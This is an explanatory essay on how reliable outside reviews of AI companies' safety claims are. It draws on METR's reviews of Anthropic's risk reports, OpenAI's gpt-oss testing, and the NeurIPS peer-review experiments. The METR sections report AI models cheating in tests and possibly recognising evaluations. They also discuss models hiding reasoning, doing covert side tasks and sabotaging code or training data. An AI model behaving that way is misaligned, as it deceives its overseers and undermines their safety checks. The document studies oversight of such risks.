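# How Reliable Is External Review of AI Safety Claims and Frameworks?

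## External review of AI safety claims and how its reliability is measured

In external review of AI safety claims, people outside an AI company look for flaws in its statements about the dangers of its models. The practice is young. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first set of safety rules in September 2023. By May 2025, twelve companies had such rules (Homewood, Williams et al., *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, 2025). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

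### What the companies claim

Reviewers mostly deal with three sorts of document, and each makes a different sort of claim.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for which AI risks it tests for, which thresholds matter, and what it will do when a model reaches one, so its claims are conditional. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain filters on dangerous exchanges, controls on who gets exemptions from those filters, and security measures. How much companies promise varies a good deal. In early versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated what it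 plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

A risk report presents evidence for a factual claim about how large a given risk from a company's models is. The claim covers particular models on a particular date. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report every three to six months. Each is meant to describe the threats Anthropic considered, its evidence on what the models can do and tend to do, the protections in place, the risk that remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

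A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can be a separate document or part of a risk report. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has roughly this form. Its argument rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's list of threats is sufficient.

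A short example shows what there is to review in such an argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, offers a sample claim: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". Suppose a company supports it with a test of questions about laboratory procedure. The argument then looks something like this:

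- Evidence: the model scored below the company's danger line on the questions.
- Premise: the company has thought of all the serious ways in which a weapon-maker could use the model.
- Premise: the questions are a fair stand-in for the real obstacle, which is getting the laboratory work right.
- Premise: the testers drew out the best performance of which the model is capable.
- Conclusion: the model cannot meaningfully assist.

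The three premises follow *Declare and Justify*, in which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identified complete threat modelling, valid proxy tasks and adequate elicitation as assumptions on which AI tests depend. They thought that developers could not yet justify many such assumptions well. If any one premise fails, the conclusion may be false even when the test score is accurate. For example, a model might do badly on the questions and still help at a stage nobody tested. A reviewer who checks only the score, which is the easiest of the five lines to check, has not checked these premises.

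### Four things a reviewer can examine

The framework's text is the easiest part for external reviewers to examine because it is public. They assess whether the rules would keep risk acceptable if the company followed them. Homewood and colleagues call this an adequacy review and extend it to how a company implements its rules.

In a compliance review, reviewers check whether a company followed its own written safety policy. Anthropic has committed to commissioning one about once a year, covering its policy's main procedures but not the substance of its safety decisions. A company with a weak framework can pass and still pose serious danger. Compliance reviews also call for different reviewers. Homewood and colleagues list the large accounting firms and law firms among the candidates, because much of the job is checking records and interviewing staff, sometimes against a list of controls.

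External reviewers also assess the argument and evidence in a risk report. Under its policy, Anthropic asks them whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, and whether it was reasonable to withhold the passages left out of the public version. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published several such reviews, including one by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based only on the company's document (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

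Finally, outsiders can test the model itself. A test result also needs a supporting argument. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI wants reports to state which claim the test set-up was meant to probe and what evidence there is that the result is valid.

Real engagements mix these kinds of examination. The embedded assessments that companies began to host in 2026 give evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents (GovAI, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*), so they allow several kinds at once. But it matters which kind a statistic comes from, because how often auditors catch a skipped procedure is weak evidence about how often scientists catch a bad premise.

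### Confirming the developer's work, and trying to break it

The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes reviews by method. In what it calls confirmation, outside reviewers work within the developer's own approach. They may re-run its tests, check whether those tests measure what the developer thinks they measure, or trace the reasoning from results to conclusion. Each activity misses different problems. Re-running a test exposes scoring mistakes and results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt, but it doesn't expose flaws in the test's design. A review of the method can expose those flaws but will miss errors in the test's code. Reading the whole argument reveals gaps in the reasoning, but the documents describe the system as its designers intended it, which may differ from the system that is running.

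The alternative is testing by independent methods, which the Forum calls robustness assessment. External reviewers choose or build their own tests, so they can find dangers that the developer did not think to look for. If two teams reach the same answer using different methods, that is better evidence than one team repeating the other's steps. But the quality of outside methods varies, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

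Either sort of work can be more or less adversarial. In an adversarial review, the reviewer tries to show that the claim is false. The Frontier Model Forum describes adversarial testing as looking for ways to defeat a safeguard, whereas an ordinary check would establish that the safeguard exists. Similarly, an adversarial reviewer of a written argument looks for a reading of the evidence under which the conclusion doesn't hold. The Forum lists common flaws to look for, including treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, selecting favourable data and dismissing contrary data, arguing in a circle, and underestimating what attackers can do.

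External review does not have to be hostile. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) models auditing on penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their computer systems. These testers combine small weaknesses in ways no checklist covers, then help the client fix them.

A reviewer can refute a safety claim only if it is specific enough to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building reviews around verifying or falsifying what developers say about safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is premature. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and outside investigators would do more good by producing and publishing new evidence. The two proposals are partly compatible,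 since new evidence would also make more precise claims possible. But if Cotra is right about current claims, it is also hard to measure how well reviewers do, because counting the errors a reviewer missed requires someone to know what the errors were.

### Five meanings of "reliable"

Someone who calls a review process reliable may mean any of the following:

- reviewers of the same material reach the same judgement;
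- they find the flaws that are there;
- they raise few false alarms, that is, they seldom report a flaw that is not one;
- their overall verdict is right;
- the verdict changes something.

An external review can do well on one measure of reliability and poorly on another. A risk report can give poor arguments for a true conclusion, so a reviewer who misses half the flaws may still be right that the risk is low. A review can also be right on every point and have no effect. Under Anthropic's policy, the formal external review can start after the chief executive has approved the report, and the reviewers then have 30 days to comment.

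Researchers have standard measures for the first three, which a simple example can illustrate. Two reviewers, A and B, each read a report containing ten claims and flag the ones they think are unsound. In this example, we also know which claims are actually unsound.

| Claim | Really flawed? | A flags it | B flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
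| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 to 10 | no | no | no |

Raw agreement is the share of claims on which A and B gave the same answer. They differ only on claims 2 and 3, so raw agreement is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

That figure flatters them, because two people who mostly say "fine" will agree often by luck. Kappa corrects for this. Each reviewer flagged three claims in ten. Had they scattered those flags at random, both would have flagged the same claim with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both would have passed it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes 58% agreement by chance alone. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

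kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so this pair's agreement was about halfway between the two. Correcting for chance agreement matters most when flaws are rare. For example, two reviewers who each flag one claim in ten at random will agree 82% of the time, but their expected kappa is 0.

The detection rate is the share of existing flaws that a reviewer or group of reviewers reports. A and B each found two of the four flaws, or 50%. Together they found three, or 75%, because each found a flaw that the other missed, in claims 2 and 3. They also both missed the flaw in claim 4 and both raised a false alarm on claim 5. Comparing A's answers with B's would not reveal these correlated errors, because the two reviewers agreed on both claims.

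Pushed a little further, the example separates agreement from accuracy altogether. Let both reviewers flag claim 5 and nothing else. Raw agreement is now 100% and kappa is 1, yet they have found none of the four flaws and their only objection is mistaken. (If neither flags anything, raw agreement is again 100%, but kappa has no value, since chance agreement is 100% as well and the formula divides zero by zero.)

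Kappa in this form suits yes-or-no judgements and other categories. For scores, such as a mark out of ten for the quality of a report's reasoning, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the things being judged and not from differences between judges. Suppose real differences between reports contribute a variance of 1 and differences between judges of the same report contribute a variance of 3. The intraclass correlation is then 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, and a single judge's score depends more on the judge than on the report. The figure also depends on how much the reports differ, so the same judges would get a lower one if the reports were all about equally good.

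### Why most of the numbers come from other fields

Computing agreement between reviewers requires many items, each assessed by several reviewers. Scientific peer review routinely provides this, because journals and conferences send each paper to more than one referee. Researchers can also plant errors in a manuscript and count how many the referees report. Financial audits can be checked in a different way, because events sometimes expose a bad one. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples.

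Few external reviews of AI safety claims are public, and Anthropic's policy allows the company to divide a report among reviewers according to their expertise. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it can leave each section with only one reviewer, so agreement between reviewers can't be measured. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this sort of review, and calls its own approach an experiment. Most of the measured results therefore have to come from peer review, auditing and safety engineering, and four differences between those fields and AI safety review affect how far the results carry over.

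One difference between external review of AI safety claims and journal peer review is secrecy. A journal's referees and readers work from much the same paper, but an AI company may withhold from the public some of the evidence its reviewers see. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Such secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the reviewers, which is one of Cotra's main reasons for wanting the evidence made public. AI reviewers can still have better access than journal referees, since an embedded assessor may see internal records and question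 staff, while a referee usually sees what the authors chose to submit.

Qualified reviewers are also in short supply. The Frontier Model Forum says few people combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity, and few organisations can do the work to a high standard. Findings from peer review about the effect of adding a third or fourth referee apply only where that many reviewers are available.

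AI systems also change quickly, whereas a published paper stays the same and a company's annual accounts describe a year that is over. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the company alters the model or the software around it. Safety frameworks change too, and Anthropic's went through five versions between February and July 2026. A review that was right when written can therefore be wrong by the time somebody relies on it. Studies of peer review have little reason to measure this kind of error.

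The hardest problem in measuring reviewers' reliability is that no later event settles most of their verdicts. Suppose a reviewer accepts a company's estimate that its models carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe over the next year, when the true chance is one in fifty. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% on the company's estimate and 98% on the true one, so it provides almost no evidence about which is right. Narrower claims are easier to settle. If a company claims that its monitoring would catch a model tampering with code, discovering a single case that the monitoring missed refutes the claim and shows that a reviewer who endorsed it was wrong.

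## How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about the dangers of its models. The first three are the best-documented reviews of AI risk reports so far, because METR described the material it received, listed each of its objections and recorded which ones Anthropic's revisions had resolved.

### How METR grades a report

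The scheme dates from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and has barely changed since. The reviewers pick out the main claims in a risk report and rate each one on three dimensions:

- Adequacy of information: does the company explain its evidence clearly, or does it leave gaps that it could easily fill?
- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the company realistic about how strong that reasoning is?
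- Agreement with the claim: do the reviewers themselves think that the evidence strongly supports it, counting evidence from other sources?

The reviewers also grade each objection. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim or sub-claim but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue would probably lead the reviewers to reject that conclusion. METR graded none of its objections in the first three reviews as critical.

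The grades measure how much an objection threatens the conclusion, not how much it weakens the argument. If the reviewers believe the conclusion for their own reasons, they will find no critical issues even in a very weak argument for it. The absence of critical issues therefore doesn't show that the argument is strong.

### October 2025: the pilot report

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for obligations it expected to take on later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It put the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 at very low but not fully negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.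 It then examined nine specific routes to harm, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models.

METR received the full report, including the passages Anthropic withheld from the public. It also received a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 did not reach a danger threshold for autonomy. Early on, the reviewers sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. They followed up some of the answers in writing and others in calls with staff. Among other things, they asked how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

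METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, agreed on all nine routes, and "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims. Its main disagreement concerned hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic argued that any complicated plan would show up there. METR replied that some misaligned reasoning is so simple that a model wouldn't need to write it out. A model might recognise a test, or lean towards a bad goal, almost automatically. METR thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so the point lowered its confidence only slightly.

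METR also raised narrower objections. Anthropic had counted the fact that users could easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model was bad at complex tasks. METR thought this was very weak evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still be good at complex tasks.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic's revisions and explanations had resolved more than 11 of the original 23.

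### March 2026: sabotage and Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the withheld passages, this time five, and a draft of the internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published on 12 March, accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but raised two major disagreements with the case for it.

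METR questioned the evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Anthropic had looked for such goals mostly in simulated situations and had found none. METR expected that the model could often tell these situations were artificial, in which case its good behaviour in them is weak evidence. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, in its own tests it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although the comparison is rough because the set-ups differed. None of this misbehaviour was severe, but an assessment that missed it could also have missed something worse. METR rated itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four general claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

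The second disagreement was about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do too much on its own was a small survey of its staff. METR didn't trust this survey to catch a dangerous ability as it emerged. METR recommended more rigorous tests, and thought tests could still establish an upper limit.

METR said it was more confident in the conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

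METR also reviewed a revised report that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR dropped two of its eight significant issues and six of its fifteen minor ones, but kept both major disagreements. One of the significant issues had been that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as practically the only source of bad goals, although other stages of training might also produce them. After the revision, METR raised its rating of the relevant claim from "mostly agree" to "agree".

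### May 2026: a survey of sixteen staff

METR's next review dealt with a different danger, that AI models might automate scientific research, with catastrophic results. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of this from Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is the clearest example of what a reviewer can find in such an argument. The argument went roughly as follows:

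1. Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research, and is not very close to doing so.
2. AI research is the field that Anthropic understands best, and it serves as an early indicator for other fields.
3. So the risk from automated research in any field is low for the time being.

Anthropic had few useful tests left to support the first step, because its models had reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests. It relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff that METR had already criticised in March. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

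Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, each could have put the chance anywhere from 1% to 45%. The form gave staff no way to be more specific, and a conclusion of "very low" in a risk report depends on that difference. METR graded this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

Only eleven of the sixteen chose the lowest answer at first. Three thought such a replacement was likely within three months and two thought it was already possible, according to figures from Anthropic that METR had quoted in March. Anthropic then sent these five direct messages. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its summary of the survey stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

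Because Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers, it could correct mistakes in only one direction. If one of the eleven had misread the question and given too low an answer, nobody would have found out. People may also find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in a conversation with a colleague than on a form. METR graded the follow-up a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

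The other problem was that Anthropic mistakenly counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and that one did not directly answer.

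METR also thought the survey's wording might nudge staff towards reassuring answers. The title and opening lines stated that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR had run its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and these made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

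METR raised two more objections, which did not concern the survey. Anthropic had given no explicit argument for the second step, that AI research would be automated before research in dangerous fields such as biology. METR thought the step was probably right but said it lacked the expertise to investigate it. METR also saw a gap between the first step and the third. If AI systems ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while people still chose the direction of research, AI research would not be fully automated, but progress might still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers.

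In the updated version of the review, METR rated the central claims like this:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields, and is not very close to it | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
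| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The middle row is the step from evidence to conclusion. METR was unsure about the step and agreed with the conclusion anyway.

The review took nine weeks, starting on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a private document with more of its evidence. METR sent back a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. Anthropic checked both versions and removed nothing, though it had a right of veto, and METR published them on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

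The two versions differ very little. The original assesses the report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR dropped two objections from the updated version. One, which it had graded significant, was about the miscounted answer. The other, a minor one, was that the report left out the word "modest" when it described the software improvements. Anthropic could fix both by editing a sentence. METR kept all its objections to the survey's design and to the argument. It rightly advises readers to use the original. The updated version's summary contains no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, so anyone who read only that summary would not learn that the published result of the survey had been wrong.

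### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion but reject the case for it because it had more evidence than Anthropic had published. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic privately answered questions about how its staff used the model, how the model scored on an index of general capability, and what sort of mistakes it made. These answers helped, but METR still thought it needed evidence from outside the company. It had its own measurements of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and early results from another test. It also knew that the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

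The outside evidence affected METR's grades. METR wrote that without this evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have upgraded some of its objections to critical if the answers had not satisfied it. So METR could have graded the same flaws more harshly in February than it did in May.

None of this is inconsistent, but it limits how much METR's agreement shows about whether Anthropic made a good decision. Months of safe public use are decent evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe to release, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. If the model had been dangerous, people might have found out only through the harm it did.

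Evidence of this sort may also be harder to find in future. Anthropic's risk reports now cover some unreleased models, as its August report shows, and those models have no public record to consult. METR's own testing is also becoming more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

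### November 2026: acceleration without full automation

Six months after pointing out this gap in May, METR produced evidence on it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

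METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was an index that combines many tests into one score, which had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

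The gap that METR named in May was real. Full automation had still not arrived by October 2026, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data that puts something close to it at the end of 2027. Anyone who had applied the February argument again that October would therefore have found no full automation and called the risk low, even though progress was running at perhaps double its old speed.

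It also had practical consequences. Under the version of its policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic treats progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

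Small differences in measurement matter here because the estimates are close to the threshold, a doubling of the pace of research. In its public August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

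The November findings do not show that METR or Anthropic was wrong in May about Opus 4.6. They also cover later models, and METR still judged the risk from the July models to be low. The findings are also uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the scores, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. If the speed-up were 1.1, the gap would hardly have mattered yet. Outsiders also cannot check most of the underlying evidence, because Anthropic had METR leave it out.

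According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that its earlier warnings biased its findings.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

METR has done similar but much narrower work for OpenAI. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain, including people who want to use it to do harm. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability.

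METR (2025) reviewed the method. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that involved drawing out the model's dangerous abilities or adding tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 working days. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from an earlier trial on a different model. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release gpt-oss.

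METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight, plus one that it considered partly addressed, which may explain the difference. The breakdown is more informative than the total:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
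| Protective measures | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

Several of the adopted changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. It mattered more than the other three biology tests because it was the only one on which o3 had not beaten the experts. METR asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test had made models look better than they were, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also added training examples that resembled the test more closely, using laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes.

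METR classed five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented. The sixth was for OpenAI to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". OpenAI answered that it judges the evidence as a whole. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had fixed thresholds internally for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them. This omission is serious because, although the other five changes improved the measurements, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what measurement would have changed its verdict without a published threshold.

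Both companies adopted recommendations from METR, so its reviews can improve a company's work. But a ratio such as 9 out of 17 is a poor measure of how willing a company is to change, because OpenAI had limited the recommendations in advance to changes it could make in under three weeks.

### Why the series gives no detection rate

METR certainly finds flaws. Counting the itemised objections in the three reviews gives these totals:

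| Review | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot sabotage report | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| May 2026, automated research | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

These counts cannot be turned into a detection rate because nobody knows how many flaws any of these reports contained. The counts were lower in May than in March, but METR reviewed only one section of a report in May and a whole report in March. Even if the documents had been the same length, a short list of flaws could mean that the report was sound or that the reviewer was inattentive.

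The number of flaws found is also less reliable than it looks. Omitting the word "modest" counts as one issue, as does a gap in the central argument. Some objections may be mistaken, since no third party decided who was right when METR and Anthropic disagreed. Others are hard to classify. In March, METR withdrew an objection about why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests for help with safety research than earlier models had, because Anthropic explained the cause privately. The report did not include that explanation, so whether METR had found a flaw depends on whether it was reviewing the report itself or Anthropic's reasoning.

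One way to know the total number of errors is to plant them, as researchers do in studies of peer review. Another is to have two reviewers work separately and estimate the total from how much their lists overlap. Anthropic's internal team also reviewed the pilot report, but METR had read a draft of that review, so any overlap might come from copying rather than independent discovery.

The series contains two examples of what METR missed, one of them involving the staff survey. In March, the reviewers wrote that all five staff who had first given alarming answers changed them after the follow-up. In May, they discovered that one of the five had never directly answered, because they were reviewing the same survey again, this time with its questions and details of the follow-up.

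The other case involved a test of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task alongside its assigned one. METR objected that further training might bring out higher scores. Anthropic then disclosed privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR found this slightly reassuring about the model, but was also slightly worried that other experiments in the report might have undetected faults.

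## How often reviewers agree

A single team wrote each of METR's reviews, so nobody knows whether a second team would have reached the same verdicts. The best evidence on this comes from a machine-learning conference that twice gave the same papers to two separate committees.

### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014, its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two committees review each one independently. They revisit the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version that their successors ran in 2021.

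| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if both committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If NeurIPS had rerun its review process with different people, they would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. The 2014 estimate is rough because each committee accepted fewer than 50 of the papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that 38% to 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again. The much larger 2021 experiment gave almost the same result.

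Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is about 0.31 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021. The 2021 figure is slightly too high because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% and kappa falls to about 0.31. Some authors lowered the measured agreement by putting most of their effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper. In 50 cases they replied to only one committee, but only two of those papers were accepted, so this can't explain much of the disagreement.

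Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) instead used published scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed there. The estimates were 20–25% for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. Huang calls them exploratory, and they may be too low, because simulating committees of four, the usual number of reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021, gave 21.9%, while the real experiment found 26.6%.

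### Do reviewers agree more about bad work?

In 2021, a second committee overturned 14.9% of rejections and 50.6% of acceptances. Each committee rejected more than three-quarters of the papers, so even committees choosing at random would have agreed on most rejections. They would have overturned 22.7% of rejections and 77.3% of acceptances. The real committees overturned about a third fewer in both cases. Corrected for chance, they agreed about equally well on rejections and acceptances, so the higher agreement on rejections is not evidence that reviewers recognise bad papers more reliably than good ones.

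Other studies differ on whether reviewers agree more about strong or weak submissions. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. The gap is partly due to where the cut-off fell, since the reviewers' scores were further apart on the poorer applications. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports the reverse pattern at a German journal, where referees agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection.

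There is better evidence that reviewers struggle to tell good work from very good work. NeurIPS committees pick a few of their accepted papers for talks, known as orals and spotlights. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, with 3 in common. If the conference had accepted only these papers, the committees would have disagreed only 8% less than if they had chosen at random, compared with 35% less at the actual acceptance cut-off.

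Cortes and Lawrence found something similar when they counted later citations of the 2014 papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but detectable (0.22). They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones.

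I would put less weight on the citation result than on the duplicated reviews.

Citations measure influence rather than soundness, and a rejected paper may receive fewer only because it was published in a less prominent venue. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

### Borderline papers

Defenders of peer review reply that we should expect committees to split on papers near the cut-off. The 2021 chairs asked the people in charge of the split papers what had happened, and got answers about 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

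The chairs also counted the disagreements again, ignoring those where a committee had marked its decision as one that could easily change. The disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%, so by this count borderline papers account for about 30% of the disagreements.

The two committees often disagreed even about papers that one of them had singled out for a spotlight. They made 48 spotlight recommendations between them, and in 26 of those cases (54%) the other committee rejected the paper, compared with 51% for ordinary acceptances. None of the six papers recommended for an oral were rejected by the other committee, but six is too few to say much. Spotlights are also an imperfect measure of how strong a committee thought a paper was, because the chairs choose them partly for their appeal to a broad audience.

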